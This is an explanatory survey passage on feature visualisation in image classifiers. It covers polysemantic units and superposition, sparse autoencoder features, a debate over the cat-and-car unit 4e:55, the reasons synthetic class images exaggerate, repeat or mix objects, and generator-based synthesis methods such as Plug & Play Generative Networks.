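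Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, make synthetic images harder to interpret. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, a plain search may produce a clear image of a cat and miss the car, or it may blend the two into an object that doesn't exist. Rewarding the search for producing several different images can bring out both subjects, but it doesn't explain why they share a unit.

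The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold five features if each feature is a direction in the plane, 72 degrees from the next. Let the first neuron's axis be at 0 degrees and the features at 36, 108, 180, 252 and 324 degrees. Ignoring cut-offs, each feature at full strength contributes the cosine of its angle to the first neuron:

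| Feature | Direction | Effect on the first neuron | Effect along the 36° direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36° | 0.81 | 1 |
| B | 108° | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| C | 180° | −1 | −0.81 |
| D | 252° | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| E | 324° | 0.81 | 0.31 |

Features A and E excite the first neuron equally, even if A is a cat and E is a car, so an image that maximises the neuron's activation can show either or both. If the search instead maximises activation along the 36-degree direction, A has about three times the effect of E. Some interference remains, but it causes few errors if the features rarely occur together.

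On this account, the researcher should look for the feature's direction instead of targeting the neuron, but nobody knows the directions in advance.

### Sparse autoencoder features as targets

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network in Flovik's recipe, tries to find these directions. It takes the activation vector a from one layer of the original network and calculates a longer list of feature activations, most of them zero:

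f_i = max(0, e_i · a + b_i)

It then tries to reconstruct a by adding up one direction d_i for each feature:

a ≈ Σ_i f_i · d_i

Training adjusts e_i, b_i and d_i to minimise

‖a − Σ_i f_i · d_i‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and usually a worse reconstruction. In a convolutional layer, the autoencoder can process the vector at each position separately. For mixed3b, this vector has 480 numbers.

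To synthesise an image for feature i, the search maximises f_i. Before the cut-off, this is the same as maximising the activation along a direction v, except that the autoencoder has learned that direction.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton tried this kind of autoencoder on the early layers. None of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b covered certain orientations well, partly because the layer also has units for double curves. Gorton found additional curve detectors among the autoencoder's features that helped to fill these gaps. The autoencoder also separated some polysemantic units into features with simpler descriptions.

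The missing curves are better evidence than a set of clear pictures would be, because the existing detectors had shown what a complete family should look like and so gave Gorton a specific prediction to check. Most features deeper in the network don't belong to such an orderly family. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its size and on λ, and a clear image for one of them doesn't show that the original network uses that feature's direction.

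### The cat and car unit reread

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped write the 2020 account of 4e:55. In an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that the account was mistaken. According to passages quoted in the newsletter thezvi, he had seen the grid of cat and car images hundreds of times before he asked what one thing they might all show, and he then concluded within seconds that the unit responds to a V shape.

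Both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle have this shape. Other images fit the same description:

- IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* lists fox faces and V-shaped flames among the things that excite the unit.
- HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and notes that round shapes inhibit the unit.
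- Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives two things that don't excite it, a dobermann's face and a snail's shell.

The pool table and the train are stronger evidence for the V shape than the original images, because they contain neither a cat nor a car. The V shape seems less able to explain the cat legs in the 2020 description. According to HeadTopics, a news aggregator, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The two accounts are therefore closer than they first appeared. The same photographs excite the unit in both, but the accounts differ on whether the grouping is arbitrary.

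Cammarata also argues more broadly that most apparently polysemantic units result from what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a unit starts with one pattern during training and gradually extends to related ones. The later patterns can have little obvious connection with the first. He gives the example of a language model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself".

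He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no units in the original's last hidden layer were interpretable, but he judged 99–100% of those in the improved version easily interpretable. Superposition should depend on how many features share the neurons. Since the number of neurons didn't change, the result suggests that poor training, rather than superposition, caused much of the confusion in the late layers. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a unit covered a broader category, such as all cars, instead of a mixture of unrelated things.

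This is a substantial result if other researchers agree with the judgements. What counts as "easily interpretable" depends on who is looking and how broad a description they accept.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. A general enough phrase can describe almost any set of photographs, so finding one after seeing them proves little. The phrase has to predict the unit's response to images that weren't used to choose it.

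Nanda also doubts that a description of a unit can be complete. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately odd example of a pointed-object unit that does something different when a unit for socks is active at the same time. HeadTopics reports the related argument that understanding a network also requires explaining how its neurons work together. An image made by maximising one unit can't resolve either concern, because it shows what excites the unit and not what later layers do with its output.

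Two follow-up studies covered only language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) traced how neurons interact with the rest of a model. They found that most neurons have one important role, or one that far outweighs the others, but they acknowledge that some are polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

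Despite that low figure, a neuron can respond to more than one subject. One of Shone and Dunlap's neurons adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. If 4e:55 works similarly, cats and cars could share a unit because later layers need the same information about both.

Drawings like those used on the curve detectors could test the V-shape description of 4e:55. A researcher could draw plain V shapes, vary their angle, size and orientation, and compare the unit's responses with those to cats and cars. If the plain shapes excite the unit about as strongly, the description is probably right. If they barely excite it, the shared outline explains only part of its response to cats and cars.

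## Why class images look recognisable but wrong

Anyone can compare the image for an output class with labelled photographs of that class, whereas researchers can disagree about what the image for a hidden unit such as 4e:55 should show. The usual faults in class images are colours that are too strong, repeated objects, parts that don't join up, several views mixed together, and things that don't belong to the object. Some of these faults are by-products of the search, while others accurately reflect what the network responds to.

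### Stronger than any real example

A logit measures evidence for a class, and the evidence can keep growing long after the image has stopped resembling real members of the class. A single feature is enough to show this. Suppose two equally common classes, A and B, differ in one number x, such as the redness of the object. In class A, x has a mean of +1, in class B it has a mean of −1, and both have a variance of 1. The log-odds, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of the two class probabilities, are

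log [p(A|x) / p(B|x)] = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

At x = 1, an average member of class A, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of A is 88%. At x = 10 the log-odds are 20, although fewer than one member of class A in a billion billion is that red. The classifier is right to favour A, since such an object would be far more likely to come from A than from B. But the gradient of the log-odds is 2 everywhere, so a search that maximises them keeps increasing x without limit.

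Subtracting a penalty of 0.1x² does stop it. The quantity 2x − 0.1x² is highest at x = 10, which is still nine standard deviations past the class mean. A penalty of x² would stop the search at exactly 1, but no single penalty suits every feature. If a feature has means of +m and −m and a variance of v, a penalty of λx² stops the search at

x = m / (λv)

and this equals m only if λ = 1/v. A faint, fine pattern with a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 would need λ = 100. With λ = 1, the search pushes this pattern to 10, which is 99 standard deviations past its mean.

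Maximising the log-probability limits how far a feature is exaggerated, because the log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can leave each feature faint when there are many. With the original penalty of 0.1x², the search stops at about x = 1.06. With 100 independent features like x, it stops when each has reached only about 0.03, because the classifier already gives class A a probability of 99.7% and making any feature more visible would gain little. Maximising the log-odds instead would push all 100 features to 10. This difference may partly explain why Simonyan and colleagues found that class probabilities gave less prominent images than logits.

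The same arithmetic may explain why parts go missing. If a second feature has the same distribution in both classes, its terms cancel out of the log-odds and the search leaves it at its starting value. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) describes ostrich heads without bodies in the images produced by earlier methods. Many birds have similar bodies, so the body may add little evidence that a bird is an ostrich.

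A researcher can check for exaggeration by comparing the synthetic image's logit with the highest logits of real photographs of the class. Stopping the search when the image's logit reaches that level limits the exaggeration, although some features may still be far too strong and others too weak.

### The most probable image is not a typical one

In the redness example, the product p(x) · p(A|x) from the probabilistic framework is highest at x = 1, so a perfect model of real images would end the exaggeration. The result would still differ from an ordinary photograph. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a search for the highest value of a(x) − λR(x) finds the mode, or most probable point, of the distribution

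π(x) ∝ exp(a(x) − λR(x))

With many dimensions, the mode can be very unlike the samples that the distribution produces.

Coin tosses show the same effect. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. Yet an actual sequence nearly always has between about 550 and 650 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences.

Zhou and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution in which d numbers vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The most probable point has every number at 0. The squared distance of a sample from that point is a sum of d terms that average 1, so samples lie about √d away. The probability that a sample lies within half that distance is at most

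exp(−9d/64)

A 224 × 224 colour image has d = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388 and the bound is smaller than 1 in 10^9,000. If each value is a pixel's difference from the average image, the mode is the average image, while practically every sample looks like static.

Zhou and colleagues also show that an imprecise search doesn't solve the problem. A search that usually ends within a short distance of the mode still misses almost all the typical samples. To reach them, its errors would have to be about as large as √d, which would make it closer to random sampling than to maximisation.

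Photographs don't follow this Gaussian distribution, so the figures don't measure how unusual a given class image is. But by the same argument, a better image model can't by itself make the maximum look like a typical photograph. The most probable image of a pepper might combine the most common colour, shape, lighting and background, which hardly any real photograph does. To produce representative images, a program has to draw samples, for example by adding enough random noise at each step.

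### Why objects repeat

InceptionV1 averages its activations over a final 7 × 7 grid of positions before calculating the class scores. Averaging and then weighting the channels gives the same result as weighting them at each position and then averaging. Apart from a constant, each logit is therefore the average of 49 scores, one from a class detector at each position.

Suppose an object covers four positions and the detector gives 10 at each of them and 0 elsewhere:

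| Image | Average over 49 positions |
|---|---|
| One object | 0.82 |
| One object, 10% stronger | 0.90 |
| Two objects | 1.63 |
| Twelve objects | 9.80 |
| Copies at every position | 10 |

Adding a second object raises the score ten times as much as making the first one 10% stronger. If the network took the maximum instead of the average, one object would score 10 and adding copies would not raise the score.

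Real detectors at this depth have receptive fields wider than the image, so the score at one position can depend on the rest of the image. A network could learn to lower its pepper score when peppers fill the frame, but this would do little to reduce its training error if few photographs of other classes are full of peppers.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks in which such interactions are impossible. Their BagNets divide the image into small overlapping patches, calculate class scores for each patch separately and average them. An image of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a normal photograph of one, because the scores for a wheel patch don't depend on whether there is a frame or saddle elsewhere in the image.

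To find out whether ordinary networks behave similarly, they covered patches of photographs with their average colour. If parts of an image contribute independently, covering several patches δ_i together should lower the logit ℓ by the sum of the separate effects:

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + Σ_i δ_i) = Σ_i [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ_i)]

VGG-16, a 16-layer network from 2014, showed almost no interaction between patches more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more. Class images should therefore be most repetitive in older networks, although Brendel and Bethge didn't synthesise any to test this.

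Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because CaffeNet has fully connected layers instead and still produces scattered peppers. Those layers have separate weights for each position, but objects appear in many places in the training photographs, so pepper features probably raise the "bell pepper" score at most positions, and extra copies again add to it.

In their multifaceted experiments, Nguyen and colleagues noted that one gradient step does two things to an ostrich image. It strengthens the ostriches already in the picture and starts new ones elsewhere. They designed a procedure called centre-biased regularisation to encourage the first effect and limit the second:

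1. Run 150 steps with very strong smoothing, which tends to leave one blurred object in the middle.
2. Enlarge the image by 20% and run another 150 steps with less smoothing and a smaller step size, choosing only crops near the centre.
3. Enlarge and refine the image once more in the same way.
4. Sharpen the middle for 30 steps, using only the central 127 × 127 pixels of the gradient.
5. Run 10 final steps over the whole image so that the edges are not much blurrier than the middle.

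For "milk can", this gave a single can where the ordinary search gave many. The images had far fewer repeated fragments overall, though the procedure doesn't guarantee a single object. But a viewer would no longer learn from the picture that a frame full of milk cans excites the output more than one can does.

### Parts without a whole

Repetition and disconnected parts often occur together, but they are different faults. An image could contain twenty complete peppers, or a single pepper with its stalk in the wrong place. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the network never learned the shape of a whole pepper, or learned it but the search failed to assemble one.

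BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without learning whole shapes. A BagNet limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels had the correct class among its five highest scores for 87.6% of photographs (its top-5 accuracy). Patches of 17 × 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the area of a 224 × 224 image, were enough to match AlexNet at 80.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%, so larger arrangements help somewhat, but most of the information needed to classify ImageNet photographs is in small pieces.

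Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs with a program that roughly preserves local features but not their positions. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. The scrambling method doesn't work on ResNets, so this result applies only to the older VGG design.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made shape and texture compete. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of another, to create 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks had to choose among 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the shares were:

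| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Their definition of texture is broad. One bottle is an object, but a picture filled with bottles counts as a texture because its statistics are the same across the whole image. Many class images are textures in this sense.

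The bias comes largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. BagNets did badly on the repainted images, and the version with patches of 9 × 9 pixels reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0%, compared with 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet. ResNet-50 can therefore learn to use larger shapes when small patches no longer suffice.

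### Texture or small shapes

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the repainted images picked up pieces of outline and colour along with the texture. The texture also filled the background, so it covered far more of the image than the shape did. This matters for networks that add up evidence across positions, as in the table of repeated objects. People answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

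Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time instead. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the blocks, or smoothed away the texture with a bilateral filter. The figures are the accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

| | 3 × 3 blocks shuffled | 6 × 6 blocks shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
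| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (a newer convolutional network) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when small blocks were out of place than when texture was missing. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on local shapes, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. Class images for animals usually contain recognisable eyes and heads, which fits this conclusion better than a pure texture bias. If only texture counted, the image could be a sheet of fur.

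For the pepper question, the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Even the basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when large blocks were shuffled, so it can't depend heavily on the overall arrangement. Among newer networks, ConvNeXtV2 and the two transformers kept almost as much accuracy as people did with large blocks shuffled, and did much better than the basic ResNet-50 with small ones. MobileNetV3 did worse than the basic ResNet-50 on both. Modern training alone raised ResNet-50 from 27.6% to 61.8% on small blocks, though some of this gain may come from training on cut-up or partly covered images, which resemble the shuffled ones.

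However, people also kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the large blocks were shuffled, even though they know what a whole elephant looks like. A viewer who can recognise shuffled images doesn't need the arrangement to do so, but may still have learned it.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a stricter test. It builds pairs of images from the same 16 square patches, which form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A classifier that only counts patches can't tell the two apart, so a model must make some use of the arrangement to get both right. As the title indicates, vision models differ in how they process whole shapes.

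How much these distortions matter depends on the subject of the photographs. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same network design on satellite and aerial photographs, its accuracy depended more on texture and less on local shape. A class such as "residential area" is a repeated pattern, so copies of houses across its class image needn't be a fault.

### Whether the search missed the whole pepper

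The same network can produce more complete objects when the search changes, which suggests that the search causes some of the distortion. After their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues had thought that networks learn only a few distinguishing features of each class and ignore the overall structure. But their multifaceted experiments on CaffeNet produced single, fairly coherent objects in realistic settings, and they argued that the network had learned the structure and context of objects as well as the distinguishing details.

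Part of this structure came from outside the network, because most of these searches started from an average of real photographs. If the starting image has a blurred pepper in the middle, a pepper in the middle of the result is much less surprising. Still, the object in the result often didn't follow the outlines in the average and was a different size. The centre-biased milk can is better evidence that the structure comes from the network, because it didn't need an average photograph. However, strong smoothing and a restricted drawing area also favour a single object.

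A search over pixels could get stuck. Suppose half a pepper adds 3 to the logit and a whole one adds 10. If the search has filled the picture with halves, completing one means painting over its neighbour. The score may fall as the neighbour fades and rise only when the new half is recognisable. Gradient ascent won't go through that dip, so the halves remain. Strong smoothing at the start helps because it settles the large shapes before details can get in the way.

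Searches through a generator, which the next section describes, also give more complete objects, but the generator can supply the structure itself.

A more direct test is to compare the scores of whole and scattered objects. A researcher could cut a photographed pepper into pieces and scatter them over a plain background, then make a control image with the same cuts but every piece in its proper place. If the control has a clearly higher logit, the network does respond to the whole and the search missed a better image. If the logits are about equal, assembling the pepper would barely raise the score, so a more thorough search would not favour a whole one.

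The evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. In older ImageNet networks, getting the overall arrangement right raises the class score only slightly, and a search over pixels is bad at finding arrangements that raise the score so little.

### Several views in one picture

A class usually includes several kinds of picture, which researchers call facets. The "grocery store" output, for example, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to the front of the shop seen from the car park. If the logit adds up local evidence, a patch of fruit in one corner and a piece of shopfront in another both raise it, even if they don't fit together. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that when the search starts from random noise, different areas of the picture develop into different facets. This would also explain some of the unnatural colours, since a bell pepper image may combine red,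 yellow and green peppers.

Their remedy, multifaceted feature visualisation, gives each facet its own starting image:

1. Collect about 1,300 training photographs of the class.
2. Run them through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer for each.
3. Reduce each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
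4. Place the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
5. Divide the map into 10 clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest cluster centre.
6. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre.
7. Run activation maximisation from each average, with total variation and jitter as constraints.

For "bell pepper", this gave separate images of a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green ones on the plant. For "movie theater", some images showed rows of seats and others showed the building at night. The colours were also more natural. Earlier methods tended to produce similar background colours for every class, whereas these images had blue skies or underwater scenes where appropriate.

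Nguyen and colleagues blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started a search from each blend. The search usually produced one facet or the other and rarely a mixture. So the target doesn't strongly favour mixtures when the starting image gives the whole picture a common layout. Mixtures may be more likely when the search starts from random noise, because nothing coordinates the different areas of the image.

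A facet image can score higher for another class than for its own. Some of the "grocery store" images, which showed produce, scored higher for "custard apple" or "fig". Many photographs in the grocery store class show little except fruit, so these images reflect the training data fairly well.

The method can also miss a facet. When the search started from images of stuffed or sliced peppers, it produced a whole pepper. The network may give stuffing little weight, or whole peppers may be so common in training that the search reaches them from almost any starting point. The user also has to choose the number of clusters, which sets the number of images regardless of how many facets the class has.

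Hidden units can be even harder to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to them using the 1,000 validation photographs that most excited each unit. The facets looked alike in the first two layers and increasingly differed from the third layer onwards. But for one unit in the first fully connected layer, the result looked something like a turtle wearing goggles whether the starting images showed faces or cars. The photographs that excited this unit included turtles, divers, sharks and even trucks. It might detect "something underwater", a round goggle-like pattern, or several unrelated things, and the synthetic images didn't show which.

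### Asking for different images

*Feature Visualization* gets variety without sorting photographs. It synthesises several images at once and adds a diversity term, which rewards them for differing from one another. To compare images, it first calculates how strongly each pair of channels i and j is active at the same positions:

G_ij = Σ_(x,y) layer_n[x, y, i] · layer_n[x, y, j]

These numbers form the image's Gram matrix, G. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between all pairs of images p and q:

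C = −Σ_p Σ_(q≠p) (G_p · G_q) / (‖G_p‖ ‖G_q‖)

where each matrix is treated as one long vector. The search maximises C together with the activations.

For example, in a layer with two channels, two images have a similarity of 1 if only channel 1 is active in both, even when the active positions are at opposite ends of the picture. If the second image instead excites both channels equally at the same positions, the similarity is 0.5, and if it excites only channel 2, the similarity is 0. Changes to an object's texture or parts are therefore rewarded, but not changes to its position.

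A plain search for unit 97 of mixed4a gave one image, while adding the diversity term revealed four kinds of curved pattern. A unit in a later layer responded to several kinds of ball.

The article acknowledges that the reward for being different can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and that the images may not differ in ways that match real categories. Someone studying the ball unit would like one image of a football and another of a tennis ball, but nothing in the search favours that division. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues adds that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference to use. Another method in the survey is to activate a second unit as well. Combining "bird" with "apron", and then with "candles", gives two distinct images of birds, but the researcher has to choose the second unit each time.

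Starting from clusters works better when suitable photographs are available, because each image then corresponds to a group you can inspect. The diversity term can reveal a facet missing from the photographs. With either method, each image should strongly excite the unit by itself. An image that differs from the others but activates the unit weakly probably reflects the diversity term more than what the unit responds to.

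### Arms on the dumbbells

A class image can include things that are not part of the object. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) synthesised images for the "dumbbell" output of a Google network. The dumbbells in these images always had parts of a muscular arm attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The arm counts as evidence for "dumbbell" because it appears more often in dumbbell photographs than in others. Suppose arms like this appear in 80% of dumbbell photographs and 10% of the others. If the classifier treats the arm as independent of other features, seeing one changes the log-odds for "dumbbell" by log(0.8/0.1), or about +2.1, and seeing none changes them by log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.5. A search that maximises the evidence should therefore draw the arm.

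The arm in the dumbbell image is consistent with the claim that synthesis separates causes from correlates. In the world, an arm only tends to accompany a dumbbell, but in this network it apparently helps to cause the high score. The image may therefore show accurately what the network responds to, even though it misrepresents dumbbells. Removing the arm with a stronger constraint would make the picture more realistic but hide a fault in the classifier. Fixing that fault requires different training photographs, such as ones of dumbbells lying on the floor.

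BagNets offer clearer evidence that classifiers can use context in this way, because their patch scores show exactly which parts of an image support a class. Brendel and Bethge found that for the tench, a large fish, the highest-scoring patches often showed fingers against a greenish background. Anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. The patches for "groom" often showed the place where a suit meets a neck.

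The context can also come from the starting image. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the centre-biased search drew a milk can with no setting. When they started from an averaged photograph with a blurred brown surface, the can stood on a table. The table is therefore weak evidence that the network associates milk cans with tables. When the search for "fishing reel" started from a photograph of a fish on grass, it added more fish but no reels. The extra fish are stronger evidence of an association because they were not in the photograph, and they suggest that fish raise the reel score.

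Erasing the context from real photographs is a good way to check whether the network relies on it. If removing the arm from a photograph of a dumbbell lowers the dumbbell score more than removing an equally large piece of background, the arm contributes to the score.

### Finding the cause of a fault

| Visible fault | Likely cause | Check that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Colours or details stronger than in any photograph | The logit keeps rising beyond real examples | The image's logit is far above the highest logits of photographs of the class |
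| Distinctive parts but no body | Other classes share the missing part, so it adds little evidence | Erasing that part from photographs barely changes the logit |
| Everything looks average | The search returns the most probable image under its constraints | Samples drawn under the same constraints vary much more |
| Many copies of the object | Evidence adds up across positions | Each copy erased lowers the logit by a similar amount |
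| Parts that don't join up | The network gives little weight to arrangement | Scattering the pieces of a photographed object barely changes the logit |
| Parts that don't join up | The search is stuck at a local maximum | Assembling the same parts into a whole raises the logit |
| Several views or colours mixed together | The search combines facets | Searches from different clusters give separate, coherent images with high activations |
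| Unrelated objects, such as arms | The network uses context as evidence | Erasing the context from photographs lowers the logit more than erasing other background |
| A realistic setting around the object | The starting image supplied it | The setting disappears when the search starts from noise |

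## Taking realism from real images or generative models

Hand-made constraints remove static, but they match only the local statistics of photographs. A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. The model learns what makes an image natural, so the researcher doesn't have to define it. However, some of what appears in the picture may come from the generative model rather than the unit.

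### Searching the inputs of a generator

In their 2016 work on preferred inputs, Nguyen and colleagues searched through a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to reverse part of CaffeNet. When a photograph x passes through CaffeNet as far as fc6, the first fully connected layer, it produces 4,096 activations, and these are its code E(x). The generator G has to redraw the photograph from the code:

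G(E(x)) ≈ x

The generator is trained to produce images that match the photographs' pixels, cause similar activations in CaffeNet, and are classified as photographs by a second network, which learns at the same time to tell generated images from photographs. The last aim comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs) and pushes the generator towards realistic detail.

To synthesise an image for a unit, the search looks for the code

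h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

The procedure is:

1. Freeze the weights of the generator and of the network under study.
2. Start from a random code h.
3. Draw the image G(h), run it through the network under study and record the unit's activation.
4. Backpropagate from the unit to the image, and then on through the generator to the code.
5. Change the code by a small step in the direction of the gradient, less a small L2 penalty (λ = 0.005).
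6. Clip each of the 4,096 numbers to a realistic range, from 0 to 3σ, where σ measures how much that number varies across the codes of real photographs.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6.

The clipping keeps the code close to ones the generator met in training, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it improved the images substantially.

Backpropagating through the generator removes most of the static, because static can build up only if the generator can produce it. Suppose raising one number in the code brightens two neighbouring pixels equally. The gradient for that number is the sum of the two pixels' gradients. If these are +1 and −1, as in static, they cancel and the number stays the same. If both are +1, the number rises and both pixels get brighter.

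A CaffeNet image has 154,587 pixel values, about 38 times the number of values in the code, so each code value affects many pixels at once. The resulting images had natural colours and often showed a single coherent object, such as a table lamp in the middle of the frame.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried generators trained to reverse other layers. Codes from the third and fifth convolutional layers produced images with many repeated fragments. Codes from the fully connected layers produced much more coherent images, and fc6 worked best. One explanation is that each number in a convolutional code describes a small area, so the code does not determine whether the image contains one robin or four, whereas the fully connected layers combine information from the whole image. The convolutional codes are also much longer, which may make them harder to search.

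### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The images from this method varied little. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, they looked much like the nine photographs that most excited the same unit. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) replaced the simple limits on the code with a learned model of which codes are likely, and added random noise at every step. In the survey's probabilistic framework, the update is

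h_(t+1) = h_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(y = c|G(h_t))/∂h_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(h_t)/∂h_t + N(0, ε₃²)

This is the earlier update for pixels, with the code in place of the image. The new part is a way to estimate the gradient of log p(h). It uses a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to recover a code after someone has added noise to it. If the noise has variance σ² and r(h) is the best possible guess at the original code, then

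∂log p(h)/∂h = (r(h) − h)/σ²

where p is the distribution of the noisy codes, which is close to that of the real ones when σ is small. So the direction in which the autoencoder corrects a code is also the direction in which codes become more likely.

The formula is easy to check for a code with only one number. Suppose real codes have mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.1. The best guess of the real code from a noisy value h is h/1.1, because noisy values are on average slightly too far from zero. For h = 2.2 the guess is 2, so the formula gives (2 − 2.2)/0.1 = −2. Noisy codes have variance 1.1, and the gradient of their log-probability at 2.2 is −2.2/1.1, which is also −2.

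The name refers to how users can combine the parts. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains that users can "plug in" different priors (what makes an image realistic) and different conditions (what the image should show).

The added noise should make the results more varied and more typical. But the class term weakens as the classifier becomes confident. At a probability of 99%, the target's logit has a weight of only 0.01 in the log-softmax gradient. From then on, the learned model of codes has more influence over the picture's details than the classifier.

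### How much comes from the generator

The main objection to methods that use a generative model is that nobody can tell which parts of the image come from the network under study and which from the generative model. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) calls this a key drawback.

Some of the 2016 results support them. The comparison of codes used the same units for every generator, but some generators produced coherent objects and others produced repeated fragments. The fc6 generator also rendered faces badly. For several hidden units that respond to animal faces, an older method that started from averages of photographs gave clearer images. Someone who saw only the generator's images might conclude that these units don't detect faces.

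Image quality also fell when the network under study wasn't CaffeNet, which the generator had learned to reverse. The images were worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worse still for a 50-layer ResNet. ResNet is the most accurate of the three, so the images can't be used to compare what the networks have learned. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged this limit, although they thought the networks' depth might also be weakening the gradients.

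To test whether the realism came from the generator, they trained three new networks of CaffeNet's design, each with 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 classes were the ordinary ImageNet ones. The other 1,000 contained the same photographs after one change, which was different for each network:

- The researchers cut each photograph into quarters and put them back in random order.
- They moved the red, green and blue values into the wrong colour channels.
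- They blurred the photographs.

They then used the original generator to make images for both groups of outputs. The images for the ordinary outputs often showed whole objects in realistic colours, while those for the altered outputs showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, like the photographs those outputs were trained on. So the generator can draw unnatural images when a unit responds strongly to them, even though it learned only from ordinary photographs.

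This is good evidence that the generator doesn't always impose realism. However, the test favoured the method, because each altered class had an ordinary counterpart. The colour-swapped bramblings differed from the ordinary ones only in their colours, so the network had to respond to the swap to tell the two apart. An ordinary classifier may give very little weight to some properties of an image. If it gives no weight to the colour of a lamp's base, the generator will still produce a realistic colour, and the viewer will probably take it for something the network learned.

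The same problem affects the question of whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their coherent images that CaffeNet had learned the global structure of objects. The cut-up experiment shows that a network of this design can distinguish whole objects from quartered ones when its training requires it, but CaffeNet never had to make this distinction, so the experiment doesn't show that it relies much on the whole object.

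They had another reply for images that lacked a whole object. Only about 2% of the "school bus" training photographs showed the whole bus in a standard view. They moved the standard views from five such classes into five new classes, added altered copies so that every class had about 1,300 images, and trained a network on the 1,005 classes. The new "school bus" output gave an entire bus with wheels and windows, while the output for the remaining photographs still gave partial views. The generator and the method were the same for both outputs, so the difference must come from what the network had learned.

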